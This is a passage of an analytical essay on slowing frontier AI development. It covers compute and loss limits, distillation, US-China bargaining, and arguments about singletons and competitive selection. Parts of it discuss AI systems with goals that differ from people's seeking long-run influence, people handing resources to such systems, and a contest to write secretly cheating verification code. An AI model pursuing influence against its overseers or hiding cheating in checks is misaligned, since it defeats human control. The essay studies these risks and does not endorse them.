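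Anthropic adopted a small limit of its own in November. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei's proposed law would require 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026) calls the 14-day wait inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. Even if six more generations of models separated the start of rapid self-improvement from dangerous capabilities, the waits would add up to only 12 weeks.

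Companies have sometimes slowed down without a rule requiring it. Altman said the Hugging Face breach led OpenAI to pause its own training, and in August the company said it would slow work on a new model because of cybersecurity concerns. These decisions show that a leading company can withstand a short delay. They are weaker evidence that it could withstand a long one, because OpenAI could resume whenever it chose, including when a rival started to catch up.

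### Amodei's ladder of agreements

Amodei's essay also described several agreements that the United States and its rivals might reach. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require governments to test models for dangerous abilities before release, perhaps through a global standards body. A "speed limit" on AI systems that improve themselves would be harder still.

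A full pause would go further than any of these. Amodei rejected it in the November follow-up as "both infeasible and undesirable," partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reports that Anthropic had been more open to the idea in June, when it said a meaningful slowdown or pause would need several well-funded labs in several countries to agree.

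Countries give up less under the easier agreements because these barely affect who is ahead. A country that gives up AI-designed pathogens, for example, loses little in the wider competition. A speed limit affects the competition directly, but Amodei argues that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" sacrifices little strategic advantage. That is true if everyone slows down by about the same amount. If one side cheats, a small difference in speed could matter a great deal, because self-improving AI compounds that side's lead.

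### What better algorithms do to a fixed ceiling

A ceiling on training compute limits the number of operations, but developers keep getting more from each one. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, though the true figure could have been from five to 14 months.

At that rate, in a little over two years a developer who obeyed a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP could match a model trained today with ten times as much compute. To keep capabilities where they are, regulators would have to lower the ceiling by about 65% every year.

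| Time for the compute needed to halve | When a 10²⁴ FLOP run matches a 10²⁵ FLOP run of today | Ceiling after one year that would hold capabilities steady |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 80 months | 7.1 × 10²³ |
| 8 months | 27 months | 3.5 × 10²³ |
| 4 months | 13 months | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| 2 months | 7 months | 1.6 × 10²² |

Recent progress may have been much faster than Epoch AI's estimate. In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen before, in this case text from OpenAI's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

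Suppose loss falls by the same amount each time effective compute (the number of operations multiplied by how efficiently the algorithms use them) doubles. If loss fell seven times as fast, effective compute would be doubling seven times in the period one doubling used to take, growing by a factor of 128 instead of 2. If most of that growth came from better algorithms, a fixed limit on compute would be obsolete within months.

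But METR's chart plots loss against release dates, not against the compute used for each model, so it can't show how much of the improvement a ceiling would have prevented. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests a less dramatic explanation, that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research and its unused computing capacity at almost the same time. If so, a ceiling would have prevented part of the jump, and the rest of the improvement may not continue at the same pace.

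Other measures of AI capability didn't speed up in the same way. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR hypothesised in December that models may differ in how well they use additional output, such as long reasoning. The loss data are therefore a good reason to review a ceiling often, but a poor basis for deciding how fast to lower it. Miotti's draft treaty requires a review at least once a year, but if the compute needed halves every four months, developers could get eight times as much from the same ceiling between annual reviews.

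A low ceiling might also slow the search for better algorithms, because some help only in large training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a made-up example of a technique that improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP and a factor of 4 in a run of 10²⁵. Researchers who could use only small runs might never notice it. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Davidson writes that progress might be much slower if training compute couldn't grow, but adds that METR's finding of "no foreseeable bottlenecks" is evidence against this. If Davidson's worry about scale is right, the dates in the table are too early, though techniques companies have already found in large runs would still be available.

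### Limiting results instead of compute

Regulators could avoid the problem of better algorithms by limiting what models achieve, because a better algorithm would bring a company closer to the limit just as more chips would. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes pretraining loss as a shared measure for this purpose. Kaplan (2026) describes the idea in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough.

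Companies could get around a limit on pretraining loss by improving a model after pretraining, mainly through reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good answers. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but o3 scored 149 on a capability index and GPT-4o scored 127. The limit would give companies a reason to do more reinforcement learning, much as limits on battleships led navies to build cruisers. Kaplan's company, Anthropic, worries about this because reinforcement learning has its own safety problems. Companies could also find better training methods while they waited and apply them all as soon as the limit rose.

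A commentator quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considered loss (a model's prediction error) a much better basis for pacing AI development than compute alone, because so much recent progress has come from efficiency. But compute is easier to check, because inspectors can count chips without relying on the developer. To check a loss limit, they would need the model itself and a test that the developer hadn't trained it on. A regulator could combine a compute ceiling to catch large hidden projects with a loss limit for declared ones.

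### Copying from stronger models

Distillation, training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, is another way to get more capability from less compute. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported an experiment with a model of 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). After extensive reinforcement learning, the model solved 47% of the problems from a mathematics competition. The same starting model solved 72.6% when DeepSeek instead trained it on answers from the company's much larger R1 model.

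DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples. If each was 5,000 tokens long, training would take about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP by the common rule of six operations per parameter per token. That is less than a tenth of the 10²² FLOP at which the MIRI draft starts to require permission.

Distillation undermines compute quotas for countries, because a country with few chips can copy models that another country trained with many. It does much less damage to a ceiling that binds everyone, because nobody may train a much stronger model to copy, and a copy rarely gets far ahead of the model it learned from. Developers could still copy existing models, including those published for anyone to download.

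Willison (2026) reports that Anthropic has asked for "a crack down on industrial-scale distillation operations," which train one model on another's output. A company can limit how much one customer takes from its model, but ordinary use also produces text that others can train on. Distillation therefore gradually weakens a compute limit, as do hidden chips and mislabelled research. A weakened limit may still be worth having if it delays the most dangerous systems, but it mostly burdens the restrained developers, because they don't evade it.

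### Would the leading companies write the rules?

Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the AI company Cohere, has objected that a few leading labs would write the rules for everyone else. Others suspect this is the purpose. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya wrote that Amodei's essay made the case to "concentrate enormous technological and economic power with Anthropic." In October 2025, David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, had already accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy," an attempt to shape regulation for its own benefit.

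Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, takes Amodei's concern about a race to the bottom seriously but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed to slow it. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf also criticizes Amodei's comparison of outside evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Bank supervisors have an effect because the government can impose serious penalties, and evaluators invited by a company lack that backing.

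The suspicion doesn't prove that a limit would help the leaders. A ceiling on training runs most restricts companies with enough chips to exceed it, which makes it easier for others to catch up. The smaller company in the earlier example, with 200,000 chips to its rival's two million, could still train the largest model allowed. But other rules would favor the leaders. Evaluators and audits that cost every developer $10 million a year would take 0.1% of the budget of a company that spends $10 billion and 10% of the budget of one that spends $100 million. A percentage cap on capabilities work would also preserve the larger company's advantage.

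A regulator could exempt small developers from the expensive requirements and set the cap as a number of chips instead of a percentage. If each company could use 30,000 chips for capabilities work, a company with two million chips would have no advantage in that work over one with 200,000. The larger company would then have a reason to split up, as quota owners did, because each part would get its own 30,000. The rule would therefore have to count companies under common control as one.

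Customers have a separate reason for concern, because an agreement among competitors to release better products more slowly resembles a cartel. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination would need government support for legal reasons. Government involvement would make it harder for the companies to use a safety agreement to keep prices high, provided officials don't take all their advice from the same companies. In *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, Congressman Josh Gottheimer (2026) backed the July statement and called for mandatory rules.

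### China and second place

Amodei's essay asked Washington to seek an agreement with China and also to deny it powerful AI chips, chipmaking equipment and remote access to foreign data centers. China's commerce ministry responded with hostility, calling the plan a Cold War script (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Some Americans and Britons complained instead that the plan would help China. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sided with Trump.

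In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026) argue that China won't accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. Whether a compute limit would do that depends on its design. Suppose the leader scores 100 on some measure of AI capability, the follower scores 90, and each gains 10 points a year without a limit.

| Rule | What happens to the follower |
|---|---|
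| No limit | Stays 10 points behind, which is one year of progress |
| Both slow to 5 points a year | Stays 10 points behind, which is now two years of progress |
| Only the leader slows to 5 points a year | Draws level after two years, at 110 |
| Both must stop at 110 | Draws level after two years, at 110 |

A speed limit that applies equally to both countries therefore keeps the United States ahead, which China objects to. A common ceiling, or a speed limit that applies only at the frontier, would let China catch up. The United States would lose its lead under either, so it would have reason to refuse. It might accept if it feared an uncontrolled race more than it valued being first, or if the ceiling was low enough that parity with China carried little danger.

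Negotiators could also cap total compute and let each country's share change over time. Suppose one country has 75 units and the other has 15. If the treaty raises the cap by 10 units a year and gives all of the growth to the smaller country, the two are equal after six years, and the larger one never has to switch off any chips. A country that blocked inspections could stop receiving new units. Politicians in the larger country would find the treaty hard to defend, because they would be giving up a lead for certain in return for a promise of safety.

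Goldstein and Salib want the United States to use the threat of "throttling" to bring China to a deal. The threat works by making the race without a deal worse for China. Suppose China expects 40% of the world's AI capability from an open race, but considers the race's downsides as bad as losing 5 points of that share. The race is then worth 35 points to China, so it refuses a deal that would give it 30%. If tighter restrictions would reduce its expected share from the race to 30%, the same downsides would leave the race worth only 25, and the deal would be better.

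This threat gets weaker as China makes more of its own chips. The United States already restricts chip sales, so it may have to offer to relax those restrictions in return for a limit. That would make the deal more attractive to China, but it would also give China more chips it could use to break the deal. Japan left the naval treaties even though it could expect to do worse without them, so a country may abandon a good bargain if it considers the terms humiliating.

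Lifland argues that the United States can't avoid the problem by slowing down on its own, because its lead over China is much shorter than the many years it would take to make the risks very small. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and resume slowly if negotiations failed. Amodei puts more weight on keeping the lead. The disagreement depends largely on how long safety research will take, which nobody knows.

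The two governments have taken at least one small step. During a Chinese state visit to the United States in September 2026, the White House announced a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The hotline could help each side learn about accidents before it mistakes them for attacks. It doesn't limit what either side may build, and it depends on each government being willing to report its own failures.

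### What would show that a limit works

Companies' reports that they are obeying a compute limit are weak evidence that it is restraining them, since the limit may be too high to matter. A group of companies just below the limit, with chips they would otherwise have used, would be stronger evidence, like the Icelandic boats that are just small enough to qualify for the small-boat quota. Comparing covered developers with similar ones outside the agreement, as researchers did with fisheries, would also help show whether the limit or something else had slowed AI progress.

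Evidence on whether a compute limit is working should include measures other than the one it restricts. If training runs shrink but models keep improving as fast as before, developers have probably moved their effort elsewhere. Lorica suggests tracking how much of the work of building new models is done by AI, and whether people are getting better at monitoring these systems. Monitoring matters because if it stays as poor as before, a slowdown only postpones the danger.

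Inspectors would also need to account for nearly all the chips. Suppose factories have made the equivalent of 10 million H100s and owners have declared 99% of them. The missing 1% is the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, enough to exceed the MIRI ceiling within hours. Some would be broken or misrecorded, so inspectors would have to check whether the rest were in one place.

Even good access may not produce evidence that rivals can check. METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic in October 2026, and it could publish its main conclusions about risk. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. The same conflict between verification and secrecy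 made arms control inspections difficult. A government could let inspectors report only whether a company had broken the limit, but its rivals would then have to trust the inspectors.

The most useful figure for judging whether a compute limit protects restrained developers would be how much they still spend on safety after a few years under it. If they have maintained that spending without losing compute or customers to rivals that spend less, the limit is protecting them. If they have cut it to keep up, the limit may have slowed the race, but the most ruthless companies still have the advantage.

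## Does lasting protection need a single world authority?

A treaty on AI compute would last only as long as the United States and China both wanted it to, because no authority stands above them. Mackerel quotas and warhead limits also depend on the continued consent of the countries involved. Bostrom argued that only a singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level, could permanently protect what people value.

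### Bostrom's argument in steps

1. Suppose that agents who give up everything else for growth outcompete those who don't. Bostrom thought nobody knows whether this is the default, so the whole argument is conditional.
2. Nobody can reliably keep such agents from appearing. Software minds might copy themselves without errors, but learning, growth and new combinations of mental modules could still produce ruthless ones. Some people alive today would already qualify.
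3. The remedy is therefore to change what pays, for instance with taxes and subsidies.
4. One country can do this at home. But unless its policy happens to maximize its output, it will grow more slowly than countries without such a policy.
5. Selection then returns one level up, among countries instead of individuals. The protective countries lose importance, disappear or drop the policy.
6. A singleton has no outside competitors, so it can accept lower output without losing ground to anyone.
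7. Only a singleton can therefore protect these values for good.

The two-type model illustrates steps 4 and 5. Suppose two countries start out equal. One uses a tax and subsidy to keep ruthless and restrained agents at half of its economy each, while everyone in the other is ruthless. The first country's restrained agents still spend 10% of their holdings on what they value, so its growth factor is 5% lower than the other's. By round 43, it has less than a tenth of the two countries' combined wealth. Bostrom added that a country that foresaw this might drop its policy long before then, so the damage could start almost immediately.

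His list of possible singletons includes a democratic world government, a world dictatorship, a stable alliance of leading powers and an overwhelmingly powerful, benevolent machine. Even a widely shared moral code would count if it included ways to enforce it. A singleton could leave most of life alone and step in only when something threatened its basic rules.

If any arrangement that reliably solves the world's largest coordination problems counts as a singleton, the conclusion is easier to accept but less informative, because it doesn't settle whether anyone needs a world government. Assadi notes in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that the line between one state and many can be blurred, as it was for the United States under the Articles of Confederation from 1781 to 1789.

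The argument depends most on steps 4 and 5. Step 4 assumes that restraint makes a whole country less productive, but some restraint makes it more productive. In Gürerk's experiment, the group with penalties attracted 93% of the players because its members earned more. Step 5 assumes that competition lasts long enough for small differences to add up, that a country can't hold on to what it has, and that rivals can't make binding agreements.

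Assadi makes a similar argument. Without a world government, strong coordination among separate powers, or a strong advantage for defense over attack, Assadi finds it hard to see how humanity could avoid an "evolutionary future," in which competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. Farming may be a past example. Farmers got more food from the same land than hunter-gatherers did, so their numbers grew and they tended to win fights over territory, even though early farmers were worse fed and had more disease than hunter-gatherers.

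Anyone willing to put probabilities on the three ways out can calculate a minimum chance of such a future:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither).

With probabilities of 70%, 60% and 50%, the minimum is 21%, ignoring the chance that humanity dies out first. If the three probabilities were equal, each would have to be about 21% to bring the minimum below 1%. Assadi gives no estimates, but uses the formula to show how confident someone must be to dismiss the danger. The formula assumes that nothing else could stop competition from having this effect.

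### Rivals that want growth for its own sake

Coordination fails most completely against what Carlsmith calls locusts, agents that want to expand and consume resources for no further purpose. He contrasts them with a standard example from AI safety, a machine that wants to make as many paperclips as possible. Suppose this machine and a humane civilization race to settle the same galaxies, and each could travel 1% faster by burning the galaxies it has already reached. Both would rather keep those galaxies, one for paperclips and the other for people, so both would gain from a deal to stop burning them.

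A locust gains nothing from that deal, because it has no other use for a galaxy. If it values weapons and expansion for their own sake, it also has no reason to accept an arms treaty. The others would have to keep locusts from arising or from growing too large. Bostrom thought that keeping them from arising might require a static society that banned experiments and self-improvement, and he saw no way to remove the ruthless agents who already exist that was both practical and ethical.

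Carlsmith admitted that the example is slightly unfair, because he could search all possible values for the ones that are hardest to compete with. Real competition may never produce a pure locust. But he also saw gradual pressure in that direction, because an agent that starts to value money or power for its own sake may gain an advantage over one that values them only as a means to other things. A company that treats growth as its purpose has already changed slightly in this way.

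### Can restrained agents copy the winners?

Against rivals that do want resources for something else, restrained agents may need much less protection. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) gave a more precise version of the idea of copying rivals, for AI systems whose goals differ from those of people. He assumed that for any strategy such a system could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people could use a matching one to gain about as much influence. The influence has to be flexible, like money or territory, so that people can decide later what to do with it.

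The name comes from a proof about games in which an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy. Both players would win, which is impossible, so the second player can't have a winning strategy.

Besides rivals' willingness to lie, Carlsmith described several ways Christiano's assumption could fail. Ruthless agents may save money by not caring whether their successors share their values, and some values may spread more easily by persuasion than others. He warned against taking too much comfort from the success of liberal democracies, because a hundred years of history covers few of the political systems that might compete with them.

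In the discussion of Christiano's essay, Wei Dai objected that people may not understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it. People may also care less about the distant future than an AI system does, and so save less for it. Christiano had argued in the essay that this gives the AI system only a one-time advantage, but Wei Dai thought that even a one-time loss could take away much of the future's value.

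In the two-type model, recurring spending by restrained agents helps ruthless ones far more than a one-time loss does. Suppose restrained agents hold 99 of 100 units, immediately use up 30 of them on themselves and reinvest everything from then on. The ruthless share rises from 1% to 1.4% and stays there. If restrained agents instead spend 10% of their resources every round, the ruthless share passes 90% in round 65. A one-time loss becomes serious only when it is very large, as it could be if most people cared little about the distant future. Christiano raised a related worry, that people might hand over their resources to AI systems with other goals because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

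### When defense is cheaper than attack

Copying a ruthless rival is more useful if the copying can eventually stop. As Assadi describes it, a group could compete hard until it was safe from attack, then turn to what it values. Once safe, it would no longer need anyone's agreement, so this strategy could work even against locusts.

How safe a group is depends on how much stronger an attacker has to be to win. If all resources belong to someone and the total is fixed, a power that holds 10% faces at most nine times its own strength, so it is safe from everyone else combined if a successful attack takes more than that. A power that holds 1% needs a defensive advantage of more than 99 to 1 for the same safety. If rivals can keep growing, no fixed advantage is enough. A country that starts out equal to its rival and reinvests 10% less faces a rival ten times as strong by round 22 and a hundred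 times as strong by round 44.

Assadi gives the example of the Andaman Islands' hunter-gatherers, who kept their way of life because farmers couldn't reach them by sea. A few still live that way. North Korea's economic output is about a twentieth of South Korea's, but it has far more influence than its economy alone would give it, because it has nuclear weapons and artillery that can hit Seoul. New technology could reverse such a defensive advantage. If only one country learned to block nuclear missiles, it might be able to conquer the others.

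Some futurists expect defense to have the advantage in space because distances there are so large. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will also cut groups of galaxies off from one another. Carlsmith was surprised by how confident people are about space warfare. One commenter on his talk put the chance of a defensive advantage at perhaps 80%, and so expected unchecked locusts to destroy about 20% of the future's value. The estimate is a guess, but it suggests that the case for a world authority could depend on military technology.

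### Territory that nobody owns yet

A defensive advantage protects only what someone already holds. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models a race for territory that nobody owns. Colonists land at a star, build up resources and launch "seeds" toward other stars, but many are lost on the way. Whoever reaches a star first gets it, because claims are hard to enforce against a ship traveling near the speed of light. The colonists have different aims, and no authority governs them.

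A colony that waits longer can launch more seeds. Suppose one seed in 100 survives the trip. A colony that launches 1,000 seeds after a century founds ten new colonies, while one that launches 100 seeds after 50 years founds only one. The hasty colony leaves fewer descendants, but they stay ahead and reach the next unclaimed stars first.

Let x be the distance between one generation's colony and the next, and T the time between them. After a long enough race, the colonists at the front are the ones who

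maximize x/T, subject to G ≥ 1, where G = R/(C × A).

G is the average number of seeds that a colony gets safely to the next region. R is the amount of resources the colony has for seeds, C is the amount each seed requires, and A is the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive. If G were above 1, a colony could launch a little earlier and still replace itself, and its descendants would pull ahead. Each colony at the front therefore leaves one successor on average and uses nearly all its other resources on seeds that never arrive.

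Hanson compared this to a wildfire that burns the kindling but leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. The racers would use whatever supports rapid growth and leave behind much of the starlight and other slow resources. A slower, restrained civilization might live on what they left. Hanson acknowledged that he had not closely examined slower waves of colonists. A wave traveling at 79% of the leaders' speed would cover about half as much space in the same time.

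The model also assumes the race lasts for many generations. *Space races* points out that settlers who made very long trips would need only a few generations and limited resources, so selection would have less time to work. In the two-type model, ruthless agents who start with 1% of everything have only 1.7% after five rounds.

In a later essay, Hanson (2008) wrote that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. That era could be the period before settlers leave, when one legal system might still reach them all. Bostrom suggested that a singleton, or single world authority, could delay widespread settlement until it could make every colonist want to obey its basic laws and pass that desire on. After that, it might have little left to do. Until then, it would have to include everyone able to launch a ship, because one colony ship that left early could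 start the race.

### Does competition really remove what people value?

*Moloch Hasn't Won*, by Mowshowitz, objects that pessimists treat the world as if competition were perfect, with many buyers and sellers, identical products, free entry and complete information. Real markets lack most of these features, so a company can usually treat people decently without going bankrupt. Competition hasn't forced everyone to be ruthless. Companies don't routinely sell poisoned coffee, foragers never fully died out, and the United States has complained for years that its allies spend too little on their armies.

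These examples are good evidence that v, the advantage of giving something up, is often close to zero, but they are weaker evidence about the long run. In the two-type model, ruthless agents have less than 8% of everything after 20 rounds, so anyone living then would also see mostly decent people. Assadi suggests that today's freedom may be unusual. Most people now earn far more than they need to survive, and technology changes too quickly for any set of practices to become dominant. If growth and invention eventually slow down, selection could have time to take effect. Mowshowitz also exempts very powerful optimizers such as artificial general intelligence, which leaves open the cases that worry Bostrom most.

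Millidge's deeper objection is that competition produced human values. Groups whose members helped one another beat groups whose members didn't, so people evolved affection and loyalty. They also evolved anger at cheats, which keeps cooperation from collapsing. Diversity can also survive harsh competition. Plankton compete fiercely in nearly uniform water but remain extremely diverse, partly because when one species becomes common, others benefit from specializing against it.

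Millidge doesn't think this would happen everywhere, and describes conditions that competing AI systems might not meet.

| What helps cooperative values evolve | How AI systems might differ |
|---|---|
| Agents have roughly equal power | One could become stronger than all the others combined |
| Both sides can gain from trade | Systems with a single goal may have little to trade |
| Cheating is possible, so agents need norms against it | Systems that can read one another's minds may not need such norms |
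| Agents are separate and remember one another | Two systems might merge instead of cooperating |
| Nobody can calculate every consequence | A system that could might do without moral rules |

The need for roughly equal power is a reason to limit how much anyone may hold, even if a large holder behaves well today. A coalition can restrain its strongest member only while the other members together are stronger.

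Millidge's account explains the survival of cooperation better than the survival of other values. Agents can cooperate with useful partners and still neglect anyone too weak to help or threaten them. Carlsmith made this point about kindness, though he thought consciousness might survive if every sufficiently intelligent mind has it. The survival of art and play is harder to explain. Bostrom considered whether they might last as displays of ability, like a peacock's tail, because only a capable agent has the resources to spare. He doubted it, since an auditor could check an agent's abilities using fewer resources. Some displays of this kind are also pure waste, such as the public destruction of property in contests between chiefs.

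### The risk of a permanent tyranny

A singleton can protect good values only if it has good values itself. In *What is a singleton?*, Bostrom (2006) wrote that singletons could be good, bad or neutral. In the earlier essay, he warned that creating one might raise the risk of a permanent, oppressive global regime. The danger comes from the same features that make a singleton useful. It must have no outside rivals and be able to stop any internal challenge to its constitution, and a dictator would want the same powers.

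Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan on why a world dictatorship could last longer than a national one. Its rulers would have no foreign country where they could see a better way of life. They could let science and the economy stagnate without falling behind anyone, and "Avoid all change" is an easy rule to follow. Carlsmith feared stagnation even under milder rulers, and compared it to the way guilds and monopolies keep newcomers out. He also feared that the controls might become violent, as in the myth of Cronus, who ate his children so that none could overthrow him.

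Whether to create a world authority depends on how likely it is to be a tyranny and how much of the future's potential value competition would secure without it. For a rough calculation, suppose a good authority would secure 90% of that value and a tyranny would secure none. If competition would secure only 10%, creating an authority has the higher expected value unless the chance of tyranny is above 89%. If competition would secure 80%, as the commenter on Carlsmith's talk estimated, creating an authority has the lower expected value once that chance is above 11%. Both thresholds would be lower if the tyranny caused great suffering, because that outcome would be worse than securing no value.

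Ruthless agents may need many rounds to take over, while a world authority could turn tyrannical in a few years and never give up power. That is a reason to wait before creating one, as long as waiting doesn't let the ruthless grow too strong to stop. Bostrom left open what anyone should do now, even if only a singleton could prevent the worst outcome.

A world government might not last either. Assadi notes that no state has ever ruled the whole world, and that even a million years of world government would cover only a tiny part of the time left for life on Earth. Assadi also suspects that trying to prevent a future shaped by evolution may achieve little. The worry about such a future is most convincing to people who think leaders have little control over history, and they should also doubt that today's leaders can prevent it.

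### Coalitions, secure shares and overlapping authorities

A coalition can hold back the most ruthless powers without including everyone. Suppose restrained countries hold 80% of the world's wealth and, as in the earlier example, have a growth factor 5% below that of the rest. If they do nothing, they lose their majority in round 28. But if they can reduce the outsiders' growth factor by the same 5%, for instance by restricting trade, they can keep their share indefinitely. Unlike a world government, the coalition wouldn't need to run the other countries, but it would have to act while it was still large.

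Bostrom thought a conflict between ruthless and restrained agents would probably involve shifting alliances, with both types on each side. If advanced minds could prove they were permanently committed to an alliance, some restrained agents might get lasting protection by joining the winners early. He regarded such an alliance as a singleton reached by a wasteful and dangerous route.

Members of a less permanent coalition need some other way to trust one another. Assadi mentions a proposal that countries deposit large sums before a treaty starts and lose the money if they break it. A more speculative idea is for rivals to build a machine together that enforces their agreement. A 2015 programming contest shows how hard that would be. Contestants had to write a program that appeared to check honestly whether an object was a nuclear warhead but secretly let one side cheat. The winning program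 could identify an object with very little nuclear material as a real warhead, so a country could have used it to get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

Another option is to guarantee everyone a share and let them use it as they like. This extends the idea of quotas that owners can't sell. A locust with 1% of all resources could burn its whole share, but 99% would remain for the others. The authority would need to guard boundaries and divide unclaimed territory in advance, but it wouldn't need to judge anyone's values or run a tax system. Like other quotas, these shares would make the starting distribution permanent, including whatever the ruthless had gained by then.

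Guarding boundaries isn't enough if an agent can do great harm within its own territory. It could be cruel to the minds that live there, for example. The commenter on Carlsmith's talk raised another example, vacuum decay, a hypothetical physical process that would destroy everything it reached. If an agent with few resources could set it off, someone would have to prevent that everywhere. That risk is a stronger argument for a worldwide authority than the slow growth of ruthless agents, because a single failure to prevent vacuum decay could never be reversed.

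Separate authorities could also share the work, as in Ostrom's polycentric systems. One body might inspect weapons while another allocated territory, and courts independent of both could hear complaints. A would-be tyrant would then have to capture several bodies instead of one. Assadi points to existing coordination without a world state, including the worldwide campaign against ozone-damaging chemicals and the system that routes internet traffic between networks.

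When authority is divided, competition can move into areas that no body covers, as it moved from battleships to cruisers. Someone has to notice the gap and extend the rules before a ruthless power gains too much from it. If the separate bodies could always do that together, they would count as a singleton under Bostrom's broad definition, even without a common government. Assadi thinks promoting coordination among separate powers may be more promising than promoting a world government. Coordination also makes mistakes easier to correct, because countries can leave a bad agreement, though this also allows a ruthless country to leave a good one.
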